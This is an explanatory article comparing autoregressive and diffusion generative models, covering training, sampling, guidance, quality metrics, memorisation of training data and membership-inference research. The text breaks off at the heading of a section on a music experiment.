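# Autoregressive and diffusion generative models compared: quality, control, data needs and leakage of training data

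## How the two kinds of model generate, and what it means for a model to leak data

Generative models learn the statistical patterns in a collection of texts, images or recordings and then produce new ones. The two main families are autoregressive models and diffusion models. An autoregressive model generates a sequence one element (or group of elements) at a time, and each new element depends on those already there. A diffusion model starts from noise or blanks and refines the whole sample over several steps. Most chatbots are autoregressive. Most image generators have been diffusion models, although Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) report in *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models* that autoregressive ones now match them in picture quality. Neither kind has become standard for music, which led Tal, Kreuk and Adi (2025), in *Auto-Regressive vs Flow-Matching*, to train one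 of each on the same recordings.

The choice between autoregressive and diffusion models affects safety as well as quality. Training sets contain personal details, such as e-mail addresses, that a model can disclose to anyone who prompts it. They also contain copyrighted books, pictures and songs, and a model that copies these exposes its developer to lawsuits and gives away other people's work. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites both worries as reasons to measure copying in these newer models. Developers also need to restrict what a model produces, and the order in which it generates affects where they can intervene. An autoregressive model fixes the opening of a text before it generates the ending, while a diffusion model works on the whole sample from the start.

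### One token at a time

A token is one discrete unit of text, or of audio or an image after compression, from a fixed list. The probability of any sequence of $n$ tokens splits into a chain of conditional probabilities:

$$p_\theta(x)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p_\theta(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the adjustable weights of the network. The split involves no approximation, since the chain rule of probability holds for every joint distribution. What the model has to learn is the factors on the right, and it does so by minimising the negative log-probability of each true next token:

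$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AR}}=-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_\theta(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Suppose the text is "the cat fell asleep", with one token per word, and the model gives these invented probabilities: 0.2 for "the" as the first word, 0.1 for "cat" after "the", 0.3 for "fell" after "the cat", and 0.5 for "asleep" after "the cat fell". The whole text then has probability 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.003, and the loss is −ln 0.003, or about 5.81. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss over a very large number of texts.

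During training, the network receives the true preceding words even where it would have predicted different ones, a practice called teacher forcing. Because the true text is already complete, the network can score all four positions in one parallel pass. During generation, the model needs one pass per token. It draws "the", appends it, draws "cat" given "the", and so on. Users can adjust how the model draws tokens. A low "temperature" concentrates probability on the most likely tokens, top-k sampling discards all but the k most likely, and greedy decoding always takes the single most likely.

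Neither kind of model requires a particular network architecture. *How Generative Models Generate* (Chen, 2026) separates the architecture, which determines how information flows through the network, from the generation route, which determines how a sample is produced. Both kinds can use the Transformer, the architecture behind most language models.

### Filling in blanks

Masked diffusion brings the diffusion idea to text. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, used it to train LLaDA, a language model with eight billion parameters. For each training text they draw a ratio $t$ at random between 0 and 1, blank out every token independently with probability $t$, and train the network to predict the missing ones from whatever remains on either side. With $\tilde{x}$ for the partly blanked text, the loss is

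$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{t,\tilde{x}}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i\ \text{masked}}\log p_\theta(x_i\mid \tilde{x})\right]$$

The weight $1/t$ compensates for there being few blanks to score when $t$ is small. Suppose $t$ is 0.5 and the blanks are the second and fourth words, so the network receives "the □ fell □". If it gives "cat" a probability of 0.2 and "asleep" a probability of 0.4, this draw contributes (1.61 + 0.92) / 0.5, or about 5.05.

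Masked diffusion models train much like BERT, an older language model that also learned by filling gaps. *Simple and Effective Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2024) shows that the diffusion loss is a weighted average of BERT-style losses. BERT used a fixed masking ratio, while diffusion training varies the ratio from no blanks to all blanks. The model needs this full range to generate text properly, because generation starts from all blanks.

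To generate, LLaDA starts from a fully masked answer whose length the user sets in advance. At each step the network predicts every missing token at once, keeps some of the predictions and masks the rest again. In going from masking level $t$ to a lower level $s$, it re-masks a share $s/t$ of them. The theory calls for a random choice of which to re-mask, but Nie and colleagues also tried keeping the predictions in which the model had the highest confidence. With two steps, the cat example might go like this:

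| Network pass | Autoregressive | Masked diffusion in two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (empty) | □ □ □ □ |
| 1 | the | the □ fell □ |
| 2 | the cat | the cat fell asleep |
| 3 | the cat fell | |
| 4 | the cat fell asleep | |

Using two passes instead of four is faster but can make the text worse, because the model chooses the tokens it fills in at the same step independently of one another. For example, if "the cat" can be followed only by "fell asleep" or "woke up", with equal probability, a model that draws both words in one step picks each separately and produces "fell up" or "woke asleep" half the time. Drawing one token per step avoids this problem but removes the saving in passes. The user can therefore trade speed against quality after training by changing the number of sampling steps.

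The two families are more alike than they appear in the table. Nie and colleagues note that the masked loss is equivalent to training an autoregressive model on all possible orderings of the tokens, instead of only left to right. This explains why a model trained with this loss can do infilling, which means generating a missing part from the context on both sides, without special training.

### Removing noise

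Pictures and sound are made of continuous numbers, and there the usual starting point is noise. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out the recipe that most later work adapted. They corrupt a clean example $y$ with Gaussian (bell-curve) noise $\varepsilon$ in a known proportion:

$$y_t=\sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\,y+\sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\,\varepsilon$$

The factor $\bar{\alpha}_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ runs from 1 to 1,000, so the last version is almost pure noise. The network receives the corrupted version and has to predict the noise that went into it:

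$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{noise}}=\mathbb{E}_{t,y,\varepsilon}\left\|\varepsilon-\varepsilon_\theta(y_t,t)\right\|^2$$

A single pixel is enough to see the arithmetic. Let its true value be 0.8, let $\bar{\alpha}_t$ be 0.25 and let the noise come out at −1. The corrupted pixel is 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.866, or −0.466. If the network predicts a noise of −0.9, reversing the formula gives an estimate of 0.63 for the clean pixel. That is in the right region but not good enough to stop at, so the sampler removes only a little of the predicted noise and asks again:

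$$y_{t-1}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(y_t-\frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}}\,\varepsilon_\theta(y_t,t)\right)+\sigma_t z$$

Here $\alpha_t$ is the share of signal variance that remains after one step, and $\bar{\alpha}_t$ is the product of those shares so far. The final term adds a small amount of new random noise. Ho and colleagues ran this update 1,000 times per image. The predicted noise is also, up to a scaling factor, an estimate of the "score", the direction in which noisy data becomes more probable. Much of the theory of these models deals with the score.

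Flow matching is a close relative that asks for a velocity instead. Draw some noise $\varepsilon$ and a data point $y$, join them with a straight line $y_t=(1-t)\varepsilon+ty$, and train the network to predict the velocity along it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FM}}=\mathbb{E}_{t,\varepsilon,y}\left\|v_\theta(y_t,t)-(y-\varepsilon)\right\|^2$$

Time now runs from noise at 0 to data at 1. *Flow Matching Guide and Code* (2024) describes the method as choosing a path, fitting the velocity by regression, and then following the fitted velocity from noise to data. Following the velocity means solving an ordinary differential equation (ODE). The simplest solver, Euler's method, repeatedly moves the sample a short distance along the predicted velocity. For example, a pixel that moves from −1 to 0.8 has velocity 1.8, and four Euler steps of length 0.25 take it through −0.55, −0.1 and 0.35 to 0.8.

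Each training path is a straight line between noise and data, but many of these lines cross, and where they cross the network can only learn the average of their velocities. The path that a sample follows is therefore curved. A straight path could be followed in one step, but on a curved path, taking too few steps makes the sample drift off it. *Mean Flows for One-step Generative Modeling* (2025) stresses that even a perfect network would face this curvature, because it belongs to the true average velocity. Later methods need only a few steps, or even one, because they train the network specifically for long jumps.

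Tal and colleagues treat diffusion and flow matching as nearly equivalent, with similar training and sampling despite their different theoretical origins. In most of the comparisons that follow, "diffusion" also includes flow matching and masked diffusion.

### Tokens, latents and mixtures

Autoregressive and diffusion models can both use either discrete tokens or continuous numbers. Developers choose the representation separately, before they choose how to generate.

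A second of recorded music holds tens of thousands of numbers, too many to predict one by one in practice, so nearly every system compresses the audio first. A neural codec does this with an encoder that shortens the signal and a decoder that rebuilds it. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, 2026) gives the figures for MusicGen, an autoregressive music model from Meta. Its codec turns 32,000 audio values per second into 50 frames and describes each frame with four tokens, each from a list of 2,048 entries. That makes 200 tokens per second, or 6,000 for a half-minute clip.

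The four tokens come from residual vector quantisation. The codec finds the entry in its first list nearest to the frame, subtracts it, finds the entry in the second list nearest to the remainder, and so on. With plain numbers instead of vectors, a frame of 7.3 and a first list of 0, 5 and 10 give 5, leaving 2.3. A second list of −2, 0 and 2 then gives 2, leaving 0.3. The first token therefore approximates the frame, and each later token reduces the remaining error. Predicting all four tokens of a frame at once would ignore their dependence on each other, as in the "fell up" example, so MusicGen delays each list's tokens by one step relative to the previous list's. The half-minute clip then takes 1,503 sequential steps rather than 6,000.

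Autoregressive models handle images similarly. Kowalczuk and colleagues describe how VQ-GAN, an image compressor, turns a picture into a small grid of tokens for the model to predict.

The continuous alternative is a latent, a compressed array of real numbers. A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a common way to get one. Its encoder outputs an average and a spread for each latent value, and its decoder rebuilds the example from a random draw around that average. The training loss combines the reconstruction error with a penalty for latents that stray far from a standard bell curve. Latent diffusion adds and removes noise in this smaller space and decodes only at the end.

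Tal and colleagues give the cleanest demonstration that the two decisions are separate. They used one encoder for both of their models, feeding its discrete token indices to the autoregressive one and its continuous vectors to the flow-matching one. All four combinations exist:

| | Discrete tokens | Continuous latents |
|---|---|---|
| **Autoregressive** | Most language models, MusicGen, the image models VAR and RAR | The image model MAR |
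| **Diffusion** | LLaDA and other masked diffusion models | Latent diffusion and flow matching for images and audio |

MAR is a hybrid of the two kinds of model. An autoregressive backbone processes the tokens generated so far and passes a summary to a small diffusion module, which generates the next continuous tokens by removing noise. In music hybrids, an autoregressive planner often produces a coarse outline (a melody, or tokens that capture lyrics and structure) and a diffusion renderer turns it into sound. LLaDA can split an answer into blocks, generate the blocks from left to right and use masked diffusion within each. Hybrids make the two families harder to compare, because a result for the whole system does not show how much each part contributed to it.

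### Steering with guidance

Both families can take a condition $c$, such as a text prompt or a class label, as an additional input. Often the model follows it too loosely. Guidance strengthens the condition by comparing the model's predictions with and without it:

$$\tilde{f}=(1+w)\,f(\text{with }c)-w\,f(\text{without }c)$$

For a diffusion model, $f$ is the predicted noise or velocity. If the network predicts 0.4 with the prompt and 0.1 without it, a weight $w$ of 2 gives 3 × 0.4 − 2 × 0.1 = 1.0. Guidance therefore amplifies the prompt's effect on the prediction. Some papers call $1+w$ the guidance weight, so "no guidance" is a weight of 1 in those papers and 0 in others.

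Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, did this with one network by hiding the condition at random during training, so that the network learns to predict both with and without it. They wanted guidance because diffusion models lacked an equivalent of low temperature, and reducing the noise during sampling produced blurry images. Guidance provides that control, making samples more typical of the prompt but, as with low temperature, less varied.

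Classifier-free guidance later spread from diffusion to autoregressive models. *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2023) applies the same formula to an autoregressive model's logits, the raw scores from which it computes next-token probabilities. Language models need no special preparation for this, because they already handle text with and without a preceding prompt. A variant replaces the empty prompt with a "negative" one that describes unwanted traits, and *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) explains how this lowers the scores of tokens that fit that description. The same form of guidance also works in masked diffusion models. Both families can therefore use guidance, though the practice is much older in diffusion.

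### Likelihood and quality scores

A sharper difference appears when somebody wants to know how probable a given text or image is under the model. An autoregressive model answers exactly and in one pass. It scores every position in parallel and adds up the logarithms, as with the 5.81 for the cat. (For audio and images the exact figure applies to the tokens, not to the original waveform or pixels.)

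A masked or Gaussian diffusion model has no such shortcut. A sample could have arisen through a huge number of intermediate states, and the exact probability sums over all of them. The training loss provides only a bound, since on average it can't be smaller than the true negative log-likelihood. It also varies widely between draws. The draw of two blanks above contributed 5.05, but if the ratio had been 0.25 and the only blank had fallen on "asleep", with a predicted probability of 0.6, the same text would have contributed 2.04. A usable figure therefore needs many draws. Nie and colleagues found that the formula above needs more than 1,000 to become stable, while an equivalent version that masks an exact number of tokens needs 128.

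*Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) describes the diffusion model's likelihood bound as tight and effective in practice, for both evaluation and training. Flow-matching models in principle allow an exact calculation, which tracks how the flow expands and contracts space along the whole path, but this requires solving another differential equation. An autoregressive model's exact likelihood and a diffusion model's bound are still different quantities, so small gaps between them in a table should carry little weight.

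Likelihood is a poor guide to image quality. Ho and colleagues trained their model on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs, once with the true bound and once with the simplified noise loss. The true bound gave slightly better likelihood (3.70 against 3.75 bits per colour value, where lower is better) but much worse pictures. In the same comparison, an older autoregressive model, Gated PixelCNN, had better likelihood than both, at 3.03, but by far the worst images of the three.

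That verdict on the images came from the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which passes real and generated images through a fixed image-recognition network, fits a bell curve to each set of features and reports the distance between the two curves. The scores were 3.17 for the simplified loss, 13.51 for the true bound and 65.93 for PixelCNN, and lower is better. The Fréchet Audio Distance (FAD) does the same for sound with an audio encoder. With means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ for the generated ($g$) and real ($r$) sets, both have the form

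$$\|\mu_g-\mu_r\|^2+\operatorname{tr}\left(\Sigma_g+\Sigma_r-2(\Sigma_g\Sigma_r)^{1/2}\right)$$

A text-match score, such as the one from the audio-text model CLAP, measures how close an output is to its prompt in a space where matching recordings and descriptions are near each other. Modrzejewski and colleagues warn that FAD depends on the encoder, the reference set and the number of clips, so figures from different papers are rarely comparable, and that it correlates only weakly with what human listeners prefer. Distances such as FAD also reward resemblance to real data, so a model that copied its training set wholesale would score very well.

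### Copying, and telling who was in the training set

A model memorises a training example when it stores the example so that it can reproduce it exactly or nearly exactly. Extraction means getting the model to output a memorised example. For images, the usual test is whether the distance between a generated picture and a training picture falls below a threshold. For text, a common test gives the model the beginning of a training passage and checks whether it continues the passage word for word under greedy decoding.

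Real users mostly get random draws rather than greedy ones, so a stricter account counts attempts. Luo and colleagues build on a definition under which a passage is extractable with $n$ tries at probability $p$ if at least one of the tries reproduces it with that probability. When one try succeeds with probability $q$, this requires

$$n\ \ge\ \frac{\log(1-p)}{\log(1-q)}$$

After "the cat", the toy model above produces "fell asleep" with probability 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, so 15 tries give a 90% chance of seeing it. Any competent model would produce such an ordinary phrase, so this doesn't show memorisation. The test is informative only for passages too long or too odd to arise by chance.

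Computing $q$ takes one pass for an autoregressive model. For a masked diffusion model, $q$ depends on the order in which the model fills the blanks, so Luo and colleagues average over several runs. They also widen the definition to let the attacker supply any part of the passage, not only its beginning, because a diffusion model can fill gaps anywhere.

In membership inference, a less demanding attack than extraction, the attacker already has an example and wants to know whether the model trained on it. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) defines this as a game in which a referee trains a model, then flips a coin to decide whether to give the attacker a training example or a new one from the same source. The simplest attack uses the model's loss on the example, because training lowers the loss on the examples it uses. If the training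 set consists of patients with a certain illness, confirming that a person's record is in it reveals that they have the illness.

Suppose an auditor has 1,000 training examples (members) and 1,000 comparable non-members. The attack gives each example a score, and the auditor sets the threshold so high that only 10 non-members exceed it, a false-positive rate (FPR) of 1%. If 300 members also exceed it, the true-positive rate (TPR) is 30%, and the result is written "30% TPR at 1% FPR". Random guessing would give a TPR of 1% at the same FPR. Of the 310 examples above the threshold, 97% are members.

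Accuracy can hide an attack's failure to identify members. Carlini and colleagues ran the loss attack on an image classifier and got 60% accuracy, where guessing would get 50%. But among the 1% of examples with the lowest losses, which the attack rates as most likely to be members, it was right only 48% of the time. It beat guessing only because it could recognise non-members. Measuring an attack at a low fixed FPR exposes this weakness, though the result still needs careful interpretation outside the laboratory. If the same 1,000 members were among 100,000 non-members, the auditor's attack would wrongly flag about 1,000 non-members, and only 23% of the examples it flagged would be members.

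The score also depends on the attack as much as on the model. An autoregressive model gives the attacker an exact probability for every token, while a diffusion model gives a loss that varies with the random noise or mask. A low TPR may mean that the model retains little about individual examples, or that nobody has yet found a good way to detect what it retains. Carlini and colleagues make the general point that models that seemed private under older attacks might be vulnerable to theirs.

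Dataset inference combines weak signals from a whole collection. A much weaker attack might produce scores that follow bell curves of equal width for members and non-members, with the members' average only a fifth of a standard deviation higher. At 1% FPR it would find only about 17 of the 1,000 members, but a statistical test can detect the difference between the two averages. Kowalczuk and colleagues use Welch's t-test at the 1% significance level and treat the number of samples it needs as a measure of leakage. Here, roughly 270 from each group would typically be enough. A publisher could therefore show that a developer had used its catalogue, even if it couldn't prove the use of any single work. The test assumes that both groups come from the same distribution. If the suspected works are older than the comparison works, or in a different style, the scores may differ for that reason alone,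 and the test will wrongly indicate that the suspected works were used in training.

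## What theory says about when each kind of model copies its training data

If an autoregressive or diffusion model reached the lowest possible loss on its finite training set, everything it generated from scratch would be a training example. Real networks copy far less than this, so the theory also has to explain why, and how long that lasts.

### The best-fitting diffusion model

Take $N$ training examples $y_1,\dots,y_N$, pick one at random and add Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, which gives $u=y+\sigma\varepsilon$. Predicting the noise amounts to predicting the clean example, as in the single-pixel calculation earlier. The network must return a single guess $D$ without knowing which example $u$ came from. If $w_i$ is the probability that it was $y_i$, the average squared error is $\sum_i w_i\|D-y_i\|^2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $D=\sum_i w_i y_i$, and Bayes'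 rule supplies the weights:

$$D^*(u)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i(u)\,y_i,\qquad w_i(u)=\frac{\exp\left(-\|u-y_i\|^2/2\sigma^2\right)}{\sum_{j}\exp\left(-\|u-y_j\|^2/2\sigma^2\right)}$$

The best possible denoiser is therefore a weighted average of the training examples. The weights come from a softmax, so they are positive and add up to 1, and the nearest examples get the largest weights.

Suppose the training set is just two numbers, −1 and +1. The formula then simplifies to $\tanh(u/\sigma^2)$. For a noisy value of 0.2 it gives:

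| Noise $\sigma$ | Weight on +1 | Output of the best-fitting denoiser | Output if the data came from a standard bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.599 | 0.197 | 0.100 |
| 0.5 | 0.832 | 0.664 | 0.160 |
| 0.1 | almost exactly 1 | almost exactly 1 | 0.198 |

For comparison, the last column shows $u/(1+\sigma^2)$, which would be the right denoiser for the whole population if −1 and +1 were just two draws from a standard bell curve. At a noise of 0.1, it leaves 0.2 almost unchanged because 0.2 is a plausible value on that curve, while the denoiser that fits the two training points moves 0.2 all the way to +1. The gap between fitting the sample and fitting the population is therefore widest at low noise, near the end of generation, where copying happens.

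*Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues, 2025) notes that a sampler using the best-fitting denoiser always ends on a training example, unless the number of training examples, $N$, grows exponentially with the number of values in each example. No dataset could be that large for pictures of 1,024 pixels.

In masked diffusion, the best prediction for a blank comes from counting instead of averaging. It is how often each token fills that blank among the training texts that agree with the visible tokens. If only one text agrees, the model copies the token from that text. A sampler that starts from all blanks and fills one per step always ends with a training text. If it fills several at once, it can mix two texts, as in the "fell up" example. Luo and colleagues study how the number of sampling steps affects extraction.

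Trained networks move towards this optimum when data is scarce. Elgorni and Lucibello (2026), in *A Minimal Masked Diffusion Language Model as an Associative Memory*, trained masked diffusion models on smaller and smaller subsets of CIFAR-10, treating each picture as 3,072 tokens. Models trained on small subsets could rebuild a training picture from 5% of its tokens, and more of the pictures they generated from scratch were near-copies of training pictures. But every model was trained for 200,000 steps, so models with smaller subsets also saw each picture more times.

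Elgorni and Lucibello also analysed a masked model with a single layer of weights. It can memorise separate examples, unlike a single linear layer in Gaussian diffusion, which can represent only a bell curve. After training on 78 handwritten digits, the masked model restored their hidden bottom halves with only a few wrong pixels. But it can't perfectly recall random binary patterns from a fixed share of their tokens once the number of patterns grows in proportion to their length.

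### The best-fitting autoregressive model

For an autoregressive model the calculation is again a matter of counting. Let $c(h,v)$ be the number of times token $v$ follows prefix $h$ in the training data. The part of the loss that involves $h$ is $-\sum_v c(h,v)\log p(v\mid h)$, and it is smallest when the predicted probabilities equal the observed frequencies:

$$p^*(v\mid h)=\frac{c(h,v)}{\sum_{v'}c(h,v')}$$

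Suppose the training set is "the cat fell asleep", "the cat woke up" and "the dog fell over". After "the", the best prediction is "cat" with probability 2/3 and "dog" with probability 1/3. After "the cat", it is "fell" or "woke" with probability 1/2 each. "The dog" occurs only once, so the model must continue it with "fell over". Sampling from the start produces each of the three texts with probability 1/3. "The dog fell asleep" has probability zero, although it is as good a sentence as the others.

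In natural text, a prefix of a dozen or so words is usually unique unless it comes from a quotation or boilerplate. A language model fitted perfectly to its training data would therefore reproduce nearly everything after the first few words of a document.

Adding Gaussian noise to a training example can produce any input, so the training loss determines a diffusion model's best output for every possible input. A model that always gives this output turns every starting noise into a training example. The autoregressive loss, by contrast, determines the output only after prefixes that occur in the training data, so the model's behaviour after a new prompt depends on how the network generalises. This is one reason extraction tests on language models supply the true beginning of a passage.

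### Copying starts late in training

A network may be too small to represent these optima. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) cites a bound under which storing separate next-token distributions for $K$ prefixes requires parameters in proportion to $K$ times the vocabulary size. For a million prefixes and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that is on the order of 50 billion parameters. The architecture can also favour smoother functions, and a finite learning rate can keep training from settling into the sharpest solutions. But diffusion models with ample capacity also generate new images, and Bonnaire and colleagues argue that the main reason is training time.

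In one experiment, researchers trained diffusion models on between 128 and 32,768 greyscale 32 × 32 photographs of faces from the CelebA dataset. The main network had four million parameters. At intervals they generated 10,000 images and counted one as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. Image quality, measured by FID, peaked after about 100,000 training steps whatever the size of the training set. Copies appeared at around 300 steps per training image, so a model trained on 1,000 images starts copying after about 300,000 steps, and one trained on 10,000 after about 3 million. Between the quality peak and the start of copying, the model produces good images that aren't copies, and this window widens as the dataset grows. Wider networks reached both points sooner, by the same factor.

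Each image comes up less often in a larger dataset, but this doesn't fully explain why copying begins later. Bonnaire and colleagues tested this by using the whole dataset in every training step, so that after a given number of steps every model had seen each of its images the same number of times. Copying still began later in models trained on more images.

Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, found the same linear law with much larger networks. Their models had about half a billion parameters and were trained on 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 images. After 262,144 steps, copies made up from 1% of the output for the largest set to 100% for the smaller ones. When they stopped training on 16,384 images at the onset of copying, the model had an FID of 5.4 and a copy rate of 0%.

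They also trained two models on sets of 2,048 faces with no image in common, then generated faces from the same noise with both. At first the two models produced nearly identical faces, so both must have been learning general features of faces. Once they began copying, their outputs diverged, each moving towards its own training set.

For text, Favero and colleagues trained MD4, a masked diffusion model with 165 million parameters and single characters as tokens, on sets of 64 to 1,024 Wikipedia passages of 256 characters each. The model first improved on unseen text and then began to reproduce its training passages. Again, the training time before copying began grew in proportion to the number of passages. The three authors know of no earlier demonstration of memorisation in a masked diffusion language model. The largest set has 262,144 characters, about as many as a short novel, so the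 experiment doesn't test whether the law holds for a dataset the size of the web.

Why should the time be proportional to $N$? Favero and colleagues answer with kernel regression, a simplified model of a network in which training fits each component of the target function at its own rate. One component of the best-fitting denoiser reflects the population as a whole, and its rate doesn't depend on $N$. The rest consists of sharp local pulls, one towards each training example. Only about $1/N$ of the noisy inputs fall near any one example, so training fits each pull at a rate proportional to $1/N$. The time needed to copy is then at least of the order

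$$\tau_{\text{copy}}\gtrsim\frac{N}{\sigma^{\nu}}$$

where $\nu$ depends on how smooth the simplified network is. Bonnaire and colleagues derive the same pair of time scales for a two-layer network whose first layer stays frozen at random values.

The argument explains the shape of the law but does not give a safe number of steps for any particular model. In Bonnaire's experiments, copying began after 300 training steps per image in the dataset. Each step used 512 images, so the network had processed every image some 150,000 times by then. Favero's model, trained on 16,384 pictures, made copies within about 2,000 passes. The two groups used different networks and optimisers. Bonnaire's group used plain gradient descent with momentum, while Favero's used Adam, which usually learns in fewer steps. A developer would have to find the onset of copying for each model, for instance by watching for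 when loss on held-out data starts to rise.

When data is scarce, stopping training early enough to avoid copying can leave a model unable to produce valid output. Favero and colleagues trained diffusion models on strings from an artificial grammar with several levels of rules. Learning the full grammar takes about 4,096 examples. A model trained on 16,384 strings learned to write valid new ones before it began to copy, but one trained on 256 produced valid strings only by copying.

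### Autoregressive models can memorise first

A model can memorise its training data before it generalises. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained small autoregressive transformers on modular division, a kind of arithmetic that wraps around at a prime number. They trained the models on half of all possible problems and tested them on the other half. Smaller models learned to solve both halves at the same time. For many primes, models above a certain size memorised the training half first and solved the test half only later, a delay known as grokking.

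Song and Ye then measured how long memorisation alone takes by training the models on random answers, which follow no rule. The number of passes through the data needed to memorise it rose steeply with the share $f$ of the model's capacity that the data would fill, roughly as $12.07\,e^{11.1f}$. This gives about 37 passes for data that would fill a tenth of the capacity and about 3,100 for data that would fill half. A larger model therefore memorises the same data in fewer passes.

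Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, found that memorising also gets faster with practice. They trained autoregressive transformers on 100,000 random strings of 100 bits, some repeated far more often than others, and halfway through replaced them all with new strings. The models memorised the new strings faster than the old ones, and because the strings were random, greater skill with language can't explain the speed-up. The largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, learned some of the new strings after seeing them once. By the end it had lost the original strings, so in this setting at least, what a model could leak depended on what it had seen most recently.

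None of these experiments trains both kinds of model on the same data at equal size and quality, so they don't show which family starts copying sooner. One reason to expect masked diffusion to be slower is that the model gets a new set of blanks on each pass through a text, while an autoregressive model gets the same prediction problems every time, one per position. A text of $n$ tokens can be masked in $2^n$ ways. Experiments with repeated text, such as those in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025), are directly relevant.

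### Typical examples may go first

The linear law describes a dataset as a whole, but some examples are more likely to be copied than others. The older view is that unusual examples are most at risk. Once a model predicts typical examples well, most of the remaining loss comes from unusual ones, so further training concentrates on them. An isolated example also has no close neighbours to share the weight in the formula for $D^*$, so it gets nearly all of it even at fairly high noise. Studies of image classifiers and language models have supported this view, and in several, rare texts made up a disproportionate share of the memorised ones.

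Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*, found the reverse: the more typical a training string was, the earlier in training the model tended to generate it. They too used an artificial grammar, with some rules more probable than others, so they could calculate exactly how typical each string was from its probability under the grammar. The training set held 20,000 different strings out of about 6.4 billion legal ones, so an accidental match was unlikely. At each checkpoint they generated 100,000 strings and recorded which training strings had appeared for the first time.

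No string occurred twice in the training set, so duplication can't be the cause. Common strings consist of parts that also occur in many other strings, and the model began to reproduce such parts before it reproduced any whole string. This weakens the case for relying on deduplication, the standard precaution of removing repeated examples before training, because a unique example can still consist of very common parts.

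Copying began later when Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues made the training data more diverse by giving the grammar more rare variants. The delay was longest when the variety was in the high-level rules rather than in surface details. They also found that just before copying began, the model overproduced the most common parts, so its output was technically new but bland.

The pattern also held for a model trained on 10,000 photographs of faces from CelebA. How typical each face was was estimated from 40 yes-or-no labels, such as "bald" or "wearing lipstick". Faces with common combinations of labels appeared earlier as copies. The labels are a crude measure of typicality, but the result is more credible because it agrees with the grammar experiment.

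The two views may conflict less than they seem to, because they rest on different measurements. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues recorded when an example first appeared in unprompted output. An attacker often already has the beginning of a passage, or has a complete record and wants to know whether it was in the training data. A rare record might hardly ever appear unprompted and still have an unusually low loss, which a membership test would detect. If so, ordinary users would mostly see copies of typical works, while people with unusual records would be more exposed to deliberate attacks. No experiment described here tests that explanation. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues also leave open whether next-token models favour typical examples in the same way.

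### How much an autoregressive model can hold

Researchers have also tried to measure how much an autoregressive model can memorise in total. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, count memorisation in bits saved. A random token from a list of 2,048 takes 11 bits to write down. If a trained model gives the correct token a probability of 1/2, one bit is enough to identify it, so the model must hold the other ten. Random strings have no patterns to generalise from, so every bit saved is memorisation. As the training set grows, the total saved rises and then levels off at the model's capacity.

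Morris and colleagues estimated a memorization capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter across hundreds of transformers with between 500,000 and 1.5 billion parameters. Doubling the precision of the weights raised capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the added precision went unused. The estimate is a lower bound because training may not find the weights that store the most data. A conference version, *How much can language models memorize?*, also reports 3.6 bits per parameter.

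Later measurements are lower:

| Study | What the model had to memorise | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random strings of tokens | about 3.6 |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random facts | 2.04–2.19 |
| Song and Ye | Random answers | about 0.785 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Random strings of bits | about 0.5–1 |

The studies use different tasks, networks, training schedules and definitions of memorisation. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, count a string as memorised at 90% accuracy, while Basareh and colleagues require every fact to be right. A spread this large suggests that "bits per parameter" describes a model together with its training method and isn't a constant of transformers.

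Basareh and colleagues tried to correct the earlier work more fundamentally. In theory, about $\sqrt{N}$ parameters can store $N$ facts with one answer each, but in earlier experiments the number needed grew in proportion to $N$. They attribute the gap to limited tuning and too little training. They searched extensively for good training settings, trained for up to 40,000 passes over the data, and found that the width a one-layer transformer needs grows only with the logarithm of $N$. With 49,920 facts, the layers of the network had 4,617 parameters, which would mean each parameter stored about 150 bits.

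That calculation leaves out the embedding table, which stores a list of trained numbers for each name in the data. At the largest size, the table held 99% of the parameters. With the table included, capacity levelled off at a little over 2 bits per parameter, consistent with an earlier estimate for made-up biographies. Better tuning clearly matters, but these experiments don't contradict the rule that capacity grows roughly in proportion to total parameters.

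At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with eight billion parameters could hold 3.6 gigabytes. Large language models train on terabytes of data, so such a model can store only a small part of it word for word. That part could still include thousands of novels, at perhaps half a megabyte each. The capacity limit doesn't determine which works the model stores.

All four estimates come from transformers that predict the next token, and they don't carry over to diffusion. A masked diffusion model might use the same network, but it has to store a text in a form that lets it fill in whichever tokens are missing. That could take more or less of its capacity than storing the text for next-token prediction.

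## A matched experiment in music: quality, control, editing and speed

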